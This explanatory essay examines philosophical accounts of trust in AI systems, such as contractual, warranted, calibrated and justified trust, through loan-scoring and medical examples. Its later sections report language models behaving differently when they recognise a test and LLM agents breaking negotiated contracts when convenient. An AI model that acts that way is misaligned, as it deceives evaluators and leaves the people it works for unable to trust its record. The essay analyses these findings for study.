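Tallant calls trusting someone to do a particular thing "contractual trust", as opposed to trusting them in general. He points out that a baby may trust its parents but cannot trust them to feed it later, because it has no thought of being fed later. Jacovi and colleagues borrow the term and claim that all human trust in AI is contractual. People can trust a system to do something other than the job its developers trained it for. For example, a model may sort medical samples poorly but reveal correlations that suggest new research, so a scientist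 might trust it for research leads but not for diagnoses.

In Hawley's account, the person I trust is also the one who has the commitment. She says that people merely rely on a shelf to hold up books, because nobody thinks the shelf is committed to doing so. A scoring model has no more of a commitment than the shelf. Jacovi and colleagues choose the word "contract" partly because it implies that the developer has an obligation. The developer then owes the behaviour that the model delivers. This division makes sense and gives the officer someone to complain to, but it means that a contract with an AI system exists only to the extent that the developer accepts it, which causes trouble when nobody has written the contract down.

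### Context

The same contract can hold in one situation but not in another. Jacovi and colleagues give the example of a medical model that does well on samples like those in its training data but badly on samples with unusual features. Kearns (2022), in *Contextual Trust*, describes lending his car to an English friend who had got his American licence in a quiet suburb. The friend then drove the wrong way down a one-way street in San Francisco. Kearns still trusts him to drive alone in the suburb but not in the city, and argues that trust typically depends on the context as well as on who trusts whom to do what.

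One could instead include the context in the action and say that Kearns trusts his friend to drive in the suburbs. Jacovi and colleagues include it in their contracts, mainly to keep their definitions short. The choice matters little as long as the context is stated somewhere. For example, the contract "the model is accurate" is dangerously incomplete if the vendor tested the model only on salaried applicants.

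Contracts and contexts together explain how one person can have different attitudes to the same system. Hoffman says he is confident that his word processor will handle simple documents, and equally confident that it will crash on long ones or ones with several high-resolution images. After each upgrade, he becomes wary of many of its functions. He concludes that trust is not a single state. Jacovi and colleagues reply that his trust under each contract can be a single state, and that he has several contracts with his word processor, so he can trust it with a letter while distrusting it with an illustrated book.

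### The definitions

With these parts in place, Jacovi and colleagues state their definitions for a human H, an AI model M and a contract C.

- M is trustworthy to C if M is capable of maintaining C. In plain words, a scoring model is trustworthy to the contract "be right about at least 90 of every 100 salaried applicants" if it can do that, whatever anyone thinks of it.
- H trusts M to C if H perceives M as trustworthy to C and accepts vulnerability to M's actions. The officer trusts the model to be that accurate if she thinks it is and is willing to bear the loss when a score turns out to be wrong. If she perceives no risk, there is no trust.
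- H distrusts M to C if H perceives M as not trustworthy to C and therefore does not accept vulnerability to M's actions. The officer distrusts the model if she thinks it falls short of 90 and, for that reason, will not lend on the strength of its scores.

Like Tallant's correction, the word "therefore" in the definition of distrust excludes the officer who gave up the model to save money.

The definition of distrust varies in strength. Earlier in *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, the distrustful person believes only that the other party *may* not act in her interest. *Are we measuring trust correctly in explainability, interpretability, and transparency research?* (2022) restates the definition with a separate symbol for the context, and in that version she believes that the machine *will* fail. Under the weaker wording, trust and distrust differ only in whether she accepts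 the risk, because anyone who perceives a risk already believes that the system may fail. The stronger wording excludes an officer who thinks the model is right 80 per cent of the time but refuses to use it because she needs 90. The formal definition covers her case best, but only if the contract includes her 90 per cent requirement.

### How good is good enough?

Most discussions of trust don't specify how accurate a model must be. No scoring model is right every time, so we can't judge whether one is capable of being "accurate" until someone sets a threshold. Ferrario (2025), in *A Trustworthiness-based Metaphysics of Artificial Intelligence Systems*, writes contracts with numerical requirements. One might require accuracy above 90 per cent, and another a false-positive rate of at most 7.5 per cent across demographic groups. A third might require the system to be running 99.9 per cent of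 the time over any 30 days, which allows about 43 minutes of downtime in total, with no interruption longer than ten minutes.

Ferrario calls the whole collection of contracts that a system has to uphold its trustworthiness profile. The profile depends on where people use the system. A tool for intensive care may need to give detailed explanations, for instance, while a spam filter may not. He also gives each system a level of trustworthiness that can change over time. In his simplest example the only contract concerns accuracy, and the level is

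τ(t) = 1 if accuracy at time t is at least 90 per cent; 0.5 if it is at least 70 but below 90 per cent; 0 otherwise.

The level tends to fall as the world comes to differ from the system's training data, and developers retrain the system to raise it again. A loan officer could use such a profile as a checklist to see what the developer had committed to and whether the system was still delivering it.

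Ferrario also uses profiles for a more ambitious purpose, arguing that two AI systems that do the same job are the same system if they have the same profile and the same level. Profiles are useful without this theory of identity, which has strange results. In his example, a model that slips from 99 to 90 per cent accuracy remains the same system, but one that slips from 90 to 89 does not. Two parcel-sorting machines that differ in accuracy and safety also count as identical if their overall levels match. An officer should be wary of the overall level for the same reason, since a system with excellent uptime can score well overall while breaking its fairness contract.

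People may also require different levels of accuracy. *Prior to Trust* (Petrolo, Kubyshkina and Primiero, 2024) defines a system as trustworthy for a given output if the frequency of that output in tests is close enough to what a particular person expects, so trustworthiness depends on the person. Suppose a model is right about 88 of 100 applicants, and two officers each accept a result within three of the number they expect. If one expects 90 and the other 95, the model is trustworthy only for the first. Jacovi and colleagues would describe this as two contracts, only one of which the model can fulfil. Their description is clearer because it shows that the officers want different things from the model, without suggesting that they disagree about it.

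Petrolo and colleagues also separate trusting a system from trusting one of its outputs. Two people know that an image classifier has passed its tests. When it labels a photograph of a Siberian husky as a wolf, one accepts the label, but the other, a dog trainer, recognises the husky and rejects it. The trainer can still trust the classifier in general, since she knew it would sometimes make mistakes.

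### Contracts that nobody wrote down

Most people who depend on AI systems have never seen a list of contracts. Jacovi and colleagues allow contracts to be implicit, but they say that anyone discussing trust in AI must make the contract explicit, and they urge developers to do so. Otherwise, a user may assume a contract that the developer never meant to keep. For example, an officer might assume that the score reflects last month's factory closure, even though the vendor updates the model only once a year.

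In such a case, it is unclear whether there is a contract. By the formal definitions, the officer trusts the model to take recent events into account, and the model is not trustworthy to that contract. Both are true whether or not anyone promised anything. In Hawley's terms, she believes in a commitment that may not exist, and whether it does depends on what people can reasonably expect of a vendor. The answer determines who made the mistake. The vendor failed her if it let her believe that the scores were current, but if the first page of the brochure gave the date of the last update, she should have read it.

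People can read the same written contract differently. The best-known example is the word "fair." Jacovi and colleagues note that researchers have several formal measures of fairness, that each captures only part of what people mean by the word, and that no system can satisfy them all. Suppose 80 of 100 applicants in one group would repay, and 50 of 100 in another. A model that made no mistakes would approve 80 and 50, so its error rates would be equal but its approval rates would not. To approve 65 in each group, it would have to refuse 15 people in the first group who would repay and approve 15 in the second who would default. A vendor who promises fairness and means equal error rates can keep that promise and still disappoint every applicant who took it to mean equal approval rates. Numbers like Ferrario's help because the vendor has to specify which rate it means, but he acknowledges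 that there is no universal standard for wording contracts.

### Assistants and agents

A scoring model does one thing, so a vendor can list what it should do. An assistant that answers questions on any subject, or an agent that manages someone's email and buys her train tickets, will encounter tasks that neither the developer nor the user thought of, so no list can be complete. People handle this with each other by trusting someone in general, which Tallant's distinction allows for. Jacovi and colleagues do not allow for it, although they suggest that broad trust consists of trust under many contracts.

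One solution is to write contracts about conduct instead of tasks. "Don't spend more than 50 euros without asking me" applies even to purchases nobody has foreseen. Such limits can vary from place to place. Ferrario describes a company that introduces its general-knowledge assistant in a second, more politically sensitive country, where regulators impose stricter rules on content. The engineers adjust the assistant and add a "user safety" contract. The chief executive calls the result just another version, while the engineers think it is a different system. Whoever is right, a user who moves between the two countries should not assume that her trust is still warranted.

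Agents raise a further difficulty for the definition of trustworthiness, which requires only that a system be *capable* of maintaining its contract. Jacovi and colleagues say that both capability and intent matter with people, but they leave out intent for AI because it has none of its own and its capabilities are well defined. *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language* (2026) gives a reason to doubt that capability is enough. In its tests, agents built on large language models negotiated contracts with each other in ordinary language and then had to carry them out. The agents often left out contingencies that the language would have let them cover, and they broke contracts when it was convenient, even though keeping them would have secured the gains from trade. The paper concludes that institutions will have to give agents incentives to comply.

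These agreements were between agents, so the results don't show how an agent treats the person it works for. They do show that a machine can be able to keep a contract without tending to keep it. An officer would not call a negotiating agent trustworthy just because it *could* honour the bank's terms. One can repair the definition without attributing intentions to the agent by requiring that it keep the contract across the situations in which people will use it, including those where breaking the contract would be advantageous.

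### People with no choice

Jacovi and colleagues specify that the applicant has a choice about using the model, which excludes many people. If every bank in town uses a scoring model, an applicant who needs a loan will have to deal with one whatever he thinks of it. A loan officer whose employer requires her to follow the score is in a similar position.

Accepting vulnerability is better understood as part of the attitude of trust than as the act of going ahead when one could have stayed out. If it were that act, people with no choice about being subject to a model could neither trust nor distrust it. Yet an applicant who is sure that the model treats people from his district unfairly surely distrusts it, even as he fills in the form. He is exposed to the model but does not accept the exposure, and he would avoid it if he could. Another applicant with no more choice trusts the model if he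 is content to let it decide.

This reading fits the definition of trust as an attitude, but it makes trust harder to observe. Both applicants fill in the same form, so a bank cannot count applications as evidence of trust in its model. It would learn more by offering applicants the option of a loan officer's review, at no extra cost or delay, and seeing who asks for one.

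## When is trust in an AI warranted?

A loan applicant may trust a scoring model to decide his loan without knowing anything about the model, perhaps because he likes the bank's website. If the model is accurate, his trust will do him no harm, but most people would say he has a poor basis for it. Some researchers would say the model's quality did not cause his trust, others that he had no good reason for it, or that he trusted the model more or less than it deserved. These faults often occur together, and many papers do not separate them.

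### Trust with the right cause

Jacovi and colleagues call trust warranted if the trustworthiness of the model causes it. By this they mean that if someone changed the model's ability to keep the contract, which need only be possible in theory, the person's trust would change as a result. Suppose a loan officer trusts a model to be right about at least 80 of every 100 applicants, and the vendor secretly replaces it with one that is right about 60. Her trust was warranted if it would fall after the swap, and unwarranted if it would stay the same. The definition applies even if nobody makes the swap, but it also suggests an experiment in which researchers do.

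Their main example is a user who works with a model through a graphical interface and trusts it to predict correctly. Companies with large budgets tend to produce both polished interfaces and good models, so the two are correlated, though neither causes the other. If she trusts the model because the interface is polished, her trust is unwarranted, because it would not change if the model got worse. But the budget also paid for a good model, so the model fulfills its contract to predict correctly. Outcomes alone would not distinguish her trust from that of a colleague who had studied the model's record for a year.

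An officer who trusts a system because its interface looks polished has some reason to, since polish is some evidence of quality even though it doesn't cause it. But polish is easy to fake. Once vendors notice that officers judge by appearance, they can spend the whole budget on design, and polish is no longer evidence of quality. Jacovi and colleagues similarly warn that a user may correctly predict a model's behaviour by relying on something, such as the interface, that will be missing in other situations.

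*ClinicalVis* (Ghassemi, Pushkarna and colleagues, 2018) showed 14 clinicians the records of intensive-care patients. For each patient, the clinicians predicted whether staff should prepare a ventilator or a vasopressor, a drug that raises blood pressure, for the next 12 hours. Each clinician saw eight patients on a screen that imitated ordinary hospital software and eight on a new display with charts and a timeline. They rated their confidence in each decision from −2 to 2.

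| | Ordinary screen | New display |
|---|---|---|
| Right about vasopressors | 62.5% | 63.3% |
| Right about ventilators | 55.4% | 58.9% |
| Average confidence | 1.06 | 1.18 |
| Accuracy for patients who needed neither | 71.6% | 67.6% |
| Confidence for patients who needed neither | 1.34 | 1.47 |

The clinicians' confidence rose by a statistically significant amount. Their overall accuracy also rose, but not significantly. With patients who needed neither treatment, they became more confident and were right less often. But with patients who needed a vasopressor, accuracy rose from 50 to 69 per cent, and confidence also rose most for this group. With 16 patients and 14 clinicians, the study was too small to show which pattern would last.

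The study also supports the interface example less directly than the citation suggests. ClinicalVis displays patient records and contains no AI model, and the clinicians rated their confidence in their own decisions, rather than in a tool as Jacovi and colleagues describe. So the study is evidence that better presentation can make people surer of themselves without making them much more accurate. To detect unwarranted trust in an AI, researchers would need to make the model worse without changing the interface.

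Taken literally, the causal definition also counts some unwarranted trust as warranted. Suppose a loan officer is convinced that self-employed people are bad risks, and trusts a model because it rejects most of them. When the vendor improves the model, it approves more of them, and she trusts it less. Her trust responds to the model's capability, as the definition requires, but in the wrong direction. Jacovi and colleagues presumably mean trust that rises and falls with trustworthiness.

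Another gap is that almost any trust would break down if the model became bad enough. Even an officer who loves the screen would lose faith in it if every loan she approved defaulted. In practice, it matters how large a decline must be before she notices it and how long she takes to notice, which may be years with loans. Warrant is therefore better treated as a matter of degree. Jacovi and colleagues present it as yes-or-no for each contract, but they also refer to its level when discussing how to measure it.

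Jacovi and colleagues contrast their causal definition with the usual one in sociology, where trust was justified if the trustee did not betray it. People can be able and willing to keep a promise and still fail because they catch a cold, which makes it hard to say whether they were trustworthy. Jacovi and colleagues think that AI avoids this difficulty, but this is only partly convincing, since a power cut can stop a model too. A better reason for using a causal definition with machines is that people can experiment on them. For example, a vendor can run a model on a thousand old applications, make it worse, run it again and then restore it.

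### Trustworthy to the engineer, not to the oncologist

Philosophers use "justified" for a belief that someone has good reason to hold. Kästner, Langer and colleagues (2021), in *On the Relation of Trust and Explainability*, build this idea into trustworthiness itself. For them, a system is trustworthy to a particular person in a particular setting when both of these conditions hold, and only then:

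- (a) The system works properly in that setting.
- (b) If the person ever formed the belief that it does, that belief would be justified.

They deliberately leave "works properly" vague. Working properly can require more than meeting the written specification, so a hiring system that treats candidates unfairly does not work properly even if nobody listed fairness as a requirement. Condition (b) does not require the person to trust the system, or even to have an opinion about it. They describe an elderly person who knows that a navigation system is very reliable but will not trust it, out of suspicion of new technology. They call this failed trust. In the opposite case, a judge puts great trust in a program for assessing defendants that is racist. The judge's trust is unwarranted because condition (a) fails.

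Their notion of justification is internalist, which means roughly that it depends on reasons the person has access to. This is why one system can be trustworthy to some people and not to others. Their example is a new cancer detector that its engineer understands in detail, while his friend, an oncologist, has no insight into how it works. Suppose it works properly in her clinic, so that condition (a) holds for both of them. If the engineer came to believe this, he could point to how he built and tested it. If the oncologist came to believe it, she would be guessing, because she knows about cancer but not about this program. Condition (b) therefore holds only for the engineer.

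Kästner and colleagues' guiding idea is that a system is trustworthy for someone when it is warranted for that person to trust it. So if the engineer now takes her through his test results and she understands them, the detector becomes trustworthy to her, even though its code hasn't changed. Jacovi and colleagues, who define warranted trust in terms of trustworthiness, would say that the detector was equally trustworthy all along and that she has only now found out.

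Readers can easily miss the difference because "trustworthiness" already has two other uses. In *Understanding AI Trustworthiness*, Mehrotra, Huang and colleagues (2025) found that some researchers use the word for an objective attribute of the trustee, and others for the trustor's perception of the trustee. The relative definition matches neither use. What the oncologist would be justified in believing depends on more than the detector itself, but not on how the detector seems to her.

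The definition suits developers, who can supply evidence along with the system. It is awkward for a patient who asks whether the detector is trustworthy and is told that it is to one person but not to another. It is also unclear when someone has good reasons to trust a system but trusts it for other reasons. If the oncologist has read the test results but trusts the detector because she likes its logo, condition (b) could be read as met or unmet. It seems clearer to use "trustworthy" only for what the system can do, and to ask separately what reasons each person has to trust it and whether they trust it for those reasons.

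### Good reasons and luck

In *How Explainability Contributes to Trust in AI*, Ferrario and Loi (2022) distinguish justified trust from warranted trust. A doctor's trust in a medical program is justified if she has good grounds to believe the program will keep its contracts. It is warranted if changing the program's ability to keep them would change her belief. Either can occur without the other, but their ideal is trust that is both.

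As an example of warranted trust without justification, they describe a physician who stops checking a program's outputs because a new feature shows him summary statistics about its training data. The feature gives him no good reason to stop checking, but it is less clear how his trust would follow the program's accuracy, which it must do to be warranted. A clearer example would be a loan officer whose confidence in a model rises and falls with its successes without her being aware of it. If asked why she trusts the model, she can only say that it feels right. Her trust is warranted because it would fall if the model got worse, but on the internalist view it is not justified because she has no reasons for it.

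Conversely, trust can be justified but unwarranted. Ferrario and Loi compare this to a problem raised in 1963 by the philosopher Edmund Gettier, who showed that a justified true belief may not be knowledge, because it may be true only by luck. The usual example is someone who reads the right time from a clock that stopped exactly 12 hours earlier. She had good reason to believe the clock, but ten minutes later she would have got the wrong time from it. Similarly, the trustor has good reason to think that the AI is trustworthy, and it is, but she would have thought so even if it were not.

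They consider such cases to be of too little practical interest to discuss at length, but this may be too hasty. Suppose a vendor updates its scoring model every month, and an officer relies on a careful test report without realising that it describes last year's version. If the current version happens to be just as good, she is right to trust it only by luck, like someone who reads the correct time from a stopped clock, and she cannot tell this from the report. Anyone who uses software that a distant company keeps changing could be in the same position.

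### How much trust?

Ferrario and Loi also object that a causal link does not guarantee the right level of trust. Trust and trustworthiness both come in degrees, so a doctor's trust can change with every change in a program's quality and still always be much too high. Jacovi and colleagues overlook this because they treat "warranted" as a synonym for "calibrated", which Lee and See use to mean that the level of trust matches the system's capability.

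Recent papers still define calibrated trust in different ways. Benk and Sokol (2026), in *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment*, write that trust is "appropriate, calibrated or warranted" when the system's trustworthiness causes it, then define calibration as a match between perceived and actual trustworthiness. *On the Need to Rethink Trust in AI Assistants for Software Development* (2025) reports that philosophers call calibrated trust "well-grounded", which sounds more like having good reasons.

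Suppose the model is right about *a* applicants in every 100, and let *e(a)* be the number the officer would expect it to be right about if its accuracy were *a*. Her trust is calibrated if *e(a)* = *a* at the model's actual accuracy. It is warranted if changing *a* would change *e(a)* in the same direction. If she would always expect 15 more correct decisions than the model makes, so that *e(a)* = *a* + 15, her trust is warranted but never calibrated. If she would expect 80 whatever the model's accuracy, her trust is unwarranted, but it is calibrated as long as the model is right about 80 applicants in 100.

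The table applies this to four officers who use a model that is right for 80 of every 100 applicants. The third column shows what each officer would expect if that number fell to 65.

| What her trust rests on | Expects now | Would expect after the fall | Warranted? | Justified? | Calibrated now? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A polished screen | 80 | 80 | No | Barely | Yes, by luck |
| A sound independent test, repeated every quarter | 80 | 65, after the next test | Yes | Yes | Yes |
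| Real results, read too generously | 95 | 80 | Yes | Some trust is, but not this much | No |
| A careful report on a different version | 80 | 80 | No | Yes | Yes, by luck |

Only the officer with the repeated test meets every condition, and the repetition matters. With a single test, she would have trusted the model less if it had been worse that day, because the result would have been worse. But if that test were two years old, her trust would not fall when the model later got worse. "Manipulate" in the causal definition can mean either making the model worse from the start or making it worse now, and trust based on an old test responds only to the first.

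The generous officer keeps a record of how each loan turned out, but in every 100 cases she excuses 15 of the model's mistakes as bad luck. She therefore counts 5 mistakes when the model makes 20, and 20 when it makes 35. If the bank forbids her to use any model that is less than 90% accurate, she will still use this one at 80% and stop only when its real accuracy drops below 75%. Warranted trust can thus lead to the misuse that people hope it will prevent.

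The officer with the wrong report and the officer who likes the screen would behave identically, now and after the fall, but different people are to blame. In the first case it is the vendor, who should have labelled its report properly, since the officer checked what a sensible person would check. In the second it is the officer, who did not check anything.

A person's trust can match the accuracy of several AI systems, not just one by luck, and still be unwarranted. Suppose three vendors' budgets determine both how their screens look and how accurate their models are. The models are right 70%, 80% and 90% of the time, and an officer who judges them only by their screens correctly expects these rates. A researcher who compared her trust with the models' accuracy would find a perfect match. But if the third vendor quietly switched to the first vendor's model and kept its own screen, she would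 still expect 90% accuracy from a model that is right 70% of the time. A match between trust and accuracy across existing systems therefore cannot establish that the trust is warranted.

### When there is no right answer to compare with

All these numbers depend on somebody being able to tell when the model is right. Benk and Sokol argue that for many decisions nobody can. They imagine a hiker at a fork in the trail, in fog, with a thunderstorm approaching. A decision-support tool recommends the left path because it is shorter, which is true. She takes it, finds no trees to shelter under, slips on the wet ground and injures her head. Her trust that the path was shorter matched the facts, but whether it was the best path depended on what she wanted and on things she could not have known. They add that an AI's advice can change what its user wants, and therefore the standard by which she judges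 the advice. They think that calibration suits well-defined problems and that researchers have applied it far beyond them.

The idea of a contract partly answers this. The hiker's trust was warranted if the contract was to find the shorter path. Her mistake, if she made one, was to treat it as a contract to find the safest path. But this answer requires a contract that someone can state and check, and nobody may be able to write one for a chatbot that advises people on whether to change careers. Without such a contract, warranted trust has the same problem as calibrated trust, because there is no settled fact about the system's capability for trust to follow or match.

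### Is unwarranted trust always bad?

Jacovi and colleagues hold that trust in AI is ethically desirable only if it is warranted. Ferrario and Loi think this is probably too extreme, because trust without warrant or justification may sometimes benefit everyone concerned. Suppose the officer who likes the screen handles 100 applicants a month and would be right about 70 of them on her own. If she follows a model that is right about 80, she makes ten more correct decisions a month, even though she has no good reason to trust it. If the model becomes right about only 65 and she does not notice, she makes five more mistakes a month than she would have made alone, so two such months cancel out the gain from one good month.

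Whether her trust does good overall depends on how often the model's performance declines and how long the decline goes unnoticed. She need not be the one who notices. If the bank has a team that tests the model every month and withdraws it when it fails, her own reasons for trusting it hardly matter, because only the team's trust has to be warranted. Most airline passengers could not give a good reason for trusting the autopilot, but they lose nothing by it as long as engineers and inspectors can.

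Jacovi and colleagues support their stricter view by saying that unwarranted trust is not guaranteed to achieve its goal, but neither is warranted trust, since a model that is right 80 times in 100 is wrong the other 20. Their stronger point is that unwarranted trust may be in the interest of some parties. A vendor that can win trust with a screen has less reason to improve its model. The officer who is misled by the screen has done little wrong, but a vendor that designs it to win more trust than the model deserves has done something worse, even if no loan goes bad.

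### Distrust worth having

Jacovi and colleagues define warranted distrust similarly to warranted trust, as distrust caused by the system's inability to keep a contract. They think developers should want their users to have it. A system that keeps every contract anyone cares about may be too difficult to build, and they argue that in that case warranted distrust makes an imperfect system useful.

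The lending model in the earlier example judges 95 in 100 salaried applicants correctly but only 65 in 100 self-employed ones, so it is right about 80 per cent of the time overall. One loan officer follows it for everyone. A second officer distrusts it for self-employed applicants and passes their files to a colleague, who judges 75 in 100 of them correctly. With the same model, the second officer and the colleague are together right 85 per cent of the time. The second officer's distrust is warranted if it would fade once the vendor fixed the problem. To find out whether the problem has been fixed, the officer should keep recording the model's scores for self-employed applicants and compare them with what happens to the loans.

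Distrust may look prudent even when it is unwarranted. Suppose the vendor has promised that no more than 5 in 100 applicants with good scores will default. A loan officer lends to 60 of them, 3 default, and he stops using the model. Three in 60 is 5 per cent, so the model has performed as contracted, and the officer has given up a useful tool without good reason.

Peters and Visser recommend healthy distrust alongside trust to remedy both overtrust and disuse. Distrust can prevent disuse because the officer who doubts only the scores of the self-employed has no need to discard the others. *Healthy Distrust in AI systems* (2025) agrees that it is appropriate to trust a system on the tasks it was trained for and distrust it on others. It also argues that some people have good reason to distrust a system that satisfies every item on a checklist for trustworthy AI.

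This can happen because the checklist leaves out something that matters to them, in which case their distrust may well be warranted under a contract that nobody thought to include. But it can also happen when the system is sound. Consider an applicant from a district whose residents were overcharged for years under earlier scoring models. The bank's new model treats them fairly, but he has no way of knowing that and good reason to expect the opposite. His distrust is justified yet unwarranted, since no fault in the new model causes it. Making the model even fairer would not change his mind, so the bank would have to give him evidence he can check.

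## What gives people good grounds for trusting an AI?

Jacovi and colleagues call trust in an AI intrinsic if it rests on how the system reasons, and extrinsic if it rests on how the system has behaved under evaluation. Suppose a loan applicant from a district that lenders used to overcharge wants evidence that his bank's new scoring model is fair. The bank could show him how the model reaches its decisions, or show him the model's past decisions about people like him. Jacovi and colleagues compare the two kinds of trust to trusting a doctor because she cites respected studies, or because she has a long record of correct diagnoses or a degree from a school known for strict exams.

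### How the system reasons

A person gains intrinsic trust in a model only if she understands its real reasoning and that reasoning matches her priors, Jacovi and colleagues' term for her existing ideas about how to do the task well. An explanation that misdescribes the reasoning cannot give her this kind of trust, however clear it is.

Understanding how a model makes decisions gives people little reason to trust it unless they can also judge whether it makes them well. Suppose a hospital uses a decision tree with three questions about blood tests to choose which patients go to intensive care. A loan officer can follow every branch, but he doesn't know whether the limit in the first question should be 4 or 6, or whether the tree should use different questions. If someone changed the limit from 4 to 6 and the tree began to miss emergencies, a specialist who read it would trust it less, but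 the loan officer would see nothing wrong. Any trust he gained from reading the tree would therefore be unwarranted. Jacovi and colleagues conclude that a layperson cannot gain intrinsic trust in a model for a task that requires expert knowledge, however simple the model is.

Their other examples suggest a milder conclusion. Someone who doesn't know how to do a task may still know some ways of doing it badly. Jacovi and colleagues mention the belief that a model should not base decisions on the number of commas in a text. Similarly, the officer may be sure that a patient's surname should not affect a medical decision, and he can read the tree to check that it never uses surnames. That gives him grounds to trust the tree not to discriminate by name, but not to trust it to pick the right patients.

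How much detail an explanation needs also depends on the user's priors. An explanation can be accurate and easy to follow but leave out the one thing she wanted to know, while a rough one can be enough if it covers that. A patient whose doctor cites studies doesn't have to understand them, as long as she knows they are respectable and support the doctor's claims. Jacovi and colleagues suggest that developers write down the priors that matter for a task and build systems that conform to them. A bank could do this by asking its officers which factors a fair assessment should never depend on.

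The weakness of intrinsic trust is that the user's priors can be wrong. Jacovi and colleagues write that a model is more trustworthy when its visible reasoning matches the user's priors, which is hard to reconcile with their definition of trustworthiness as a capability. The officer who is convinced that self-employed people are bad risks would approve of the reasoning of a model that shared her prejudice. Jacovi and colleagues count a prior as relevant only if it helps to uphold the contract, and hers does not help the model to be accurate. But she cannot tell this from the model's reasoning, because she mistakes her prejudice for experience. Experts can also make the opposite mistake and distrust an accurate model because its reasoning relies on a real pattern that none of them has noticed. They would have to judge that model by its results.

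### How the system has behaved

Jacovi and colleagues describe extrinsic trust as "trust in the evaluation scheme". For this trust to be warranted, both the model and the evaluation have to be trustworthy. Ideally, a model can pass a trustworthy evaluation only if it is able to keep the contract.

No real evaluation is that strict, and the value of a pass depends on how many bad models also pass. Suppose vendors offer 100 scoring models, of which 60 can keep the contract and 40 cannot. A strict test passes 57 of the good models and 4 of the bad ones, so 57 of the 61 that pass, or 93 per cent, can keep the contract. A lenient test passes the same 57 good models and 30 of the bad ones, so the share falls to 57 of 87, or 66 per cent, which is little better than the 60 per cent chance of getting a good model by picking at random.

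Jacovi and colleagues describe three sources of extrinsic trust, one of which is the opinion of an expert who has examined the model. The expert need not trust the model himself, because he may have nothing to lose if it fails, just as a teacher can grade pupils without depending on them. The loan officer who accepts the expert's opinion is also trusting him, so Mayer and colleagues' questions about ability and integrity apply to him. She would want to know, for instance, whether the vendor paid for his report.

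A record of the model's results in actual use covers the cases people care about, but nobody chooses which cases occur. A bank that wants to see how its model performs in a recession, for example, has to wait for one. The bank may also learn late, or never, whether the model was right, so it has to rely on weaker signals, such as whether a borrower has paid on time so far.

Test sets, which are collections of examples with known answers, are usually an imperfect sample of the cases the model will handle in use, but their makers can design them to test a particular contract. To check a promise not to discriminate by race, for example, they can assemble large, realistic groups of applicants of different races and compare the model's performance on each.

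Evidence from data is good only if the data are accurate and representative, conditions have changed little since the data were collected, and the measure reflects whether the AI keeps the contract. Jacovi and colleagues state these assumptions for data, but an expert's report depends on similar ones. The table shows what a loan officer assumes when she relies on each source.

| Source | Representative evidence | Little change since | A measure that fits the contract |
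|---|---|---|---|
| Expert opinion | The expert examined the version that the bank uses | The vendor has not altered it | He means the same by "fair" as she does |
| Record from use | Refused applicants would have done about as well as the model predicted | The economy is much as it was when the bank made the loans | Early payments predict full repayment |
| Test set | It contains enough applicants like hers, with correct outcomes | People still repay for the same reasons | A good score requires the ability that the vendor promised |

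### When tests stop working

All of these assumptions can fail even for tests that the whole industry uses. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 problems taken from real software projects. An AI model writes a fix for each problem, and automatic tests check whether the fix works. In February 2026 OpenAI published an audit of 138 of the problems, which models had often failed to solve. At least 82 of them (59.4 per cent) had faulty tests that rejected correct fixes. OpenAI also found that leading models had been trained on some of the problems, and said the benchmark was no longer a useful measure of coding ability. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks progress in AI, rated the benchmark "Flawed" in September.

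These faults push scores in opposite directions. A model that wrote a correct fix every time could still fail 82 or more of the 500 problems because of faulty tests. A weaker model could gain points by reproducing solutions from its training data, which would not help it with a new problem. Adding or subtracting a fixed amount cannot correct the scores, because the two errors will differ from model to model. A company that chose a coding assistant by its score would have had grounds that looked objective but depended partly on which problems the assistant had already seen.

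A test can also fail, even if its questions and answers are sound, when the AI behaves differently because it is being tested. In 2025 and 2026, researchers and AI developers reported that some advanced language models can often tell a test from ordinary use, and that some behave differently when they do. Volkswagen's diesel cars were an earlier case, with software that detected emissions tests and reduced pollution only during them. Volkswagen programmed its cars to do this, whereas a language model can learn similar behavior in training without anyone intending it.

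Adding more test tasks doesn't help if the same clues reveal that all of them are tests. Suppose an assistant completes 1,000 test tasks without once deleting a file it should have kept. By a common statistical rule of thumb, no failures in *n* independent trials means the true failure rate is probably below 3/*n*, here 3 in 1,000. In practice nobody knows how many of the tasks the assistant recognised as tests, but if it recognised 900, only the other 100 are good evidence about ordinary use, and the limit rises to 3 in 100.

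This problem mainly affects contracts about how assistants and agents behave, because a credit-scoring model that receives only a row of figures has little information from which to recognise a test. Evaluators can make tests more realistic and draw more of their evidence from actual use. They can also study the model's internals to see whether its behaviour depends on signs that it is being tested. When they do, evidence about the model's reasoning makes the evidence about its behaviour more credible.

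### Believing a system that nobody can inspect

For many systems, nobody can follow the reasoning. Durán and Formanek (2018) discuss this problem in *Grounds for Trust* for computer simulations, which go through far more steps than a person could check. Paul Humphreys calls a process epistemically opaque to someone who does not know all the elements that matter for believing its results. It is essentially opaque if the limits of human memory and time mean that person could never know them. If justified belief required checking every step, nobody would be justified in believing the results of a climate simulation.

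Durán and Formanek answer with computational reliabilism, which adapts an idea that the philosopher Alvin Goldman proposed in 1979. According to Goldman, a belief is justified if it comes from a process that tends to produce true beliefs rather than false ones. The believer does not have to check the process as it runs. He compares it to an espresso machine. A good cup from a reliable machine makes it likely that tomorrow's cup will be good too, while a lucky cup from a bad machine does not. Durán and Formanek apply the same comparison to simulations:

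P(next result is trustworthy | reliable process) > P(next result is trustworthy | unreliable process that was lucky last time)

Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, extend this to medical AI. Their example is a program that calculates doses of chemotherapy. Hospital staff are justified in believing that a dose is right if the program is reliable, even though they cannot explain how it arrived at the figure. The evidence that it is reliable comes from outside the program. Durán and Formanek list four indicators, which would apply to the dose program roughly as follows:

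- Verification checks that the software correctly carries out the calculation its designers intended. Validation compares the doses with clinical measurements.
- Robustness analysis compares the program with others built on different principles. If they recommend similar doses, the result is less likely to come from a quirk of one design.
- A history of successes and failures shows how well the methods behind the program have worked before.
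- Expert knowledge covers the judgement of specialists who assess the program and its results.

They regard verification and validation as stronger evidence than an expert's word, which may reflect personal quirks.

Durán and Pozzi later regrouped the indicators under technical performance, scientific practice and debate in the wider community. In their example of how debate can improve the grounds for believing an AI, a system from the company BenevolentAI picked out the existing drug baricitinib as a promising COVID-19 treatment. Other researchers warned that the drug could raise the risk of herpes infections in certain patients. The team behind the system agreed to be cautious about recommending it for those patients, a conclusion that didn't require anyone to look inside the system.

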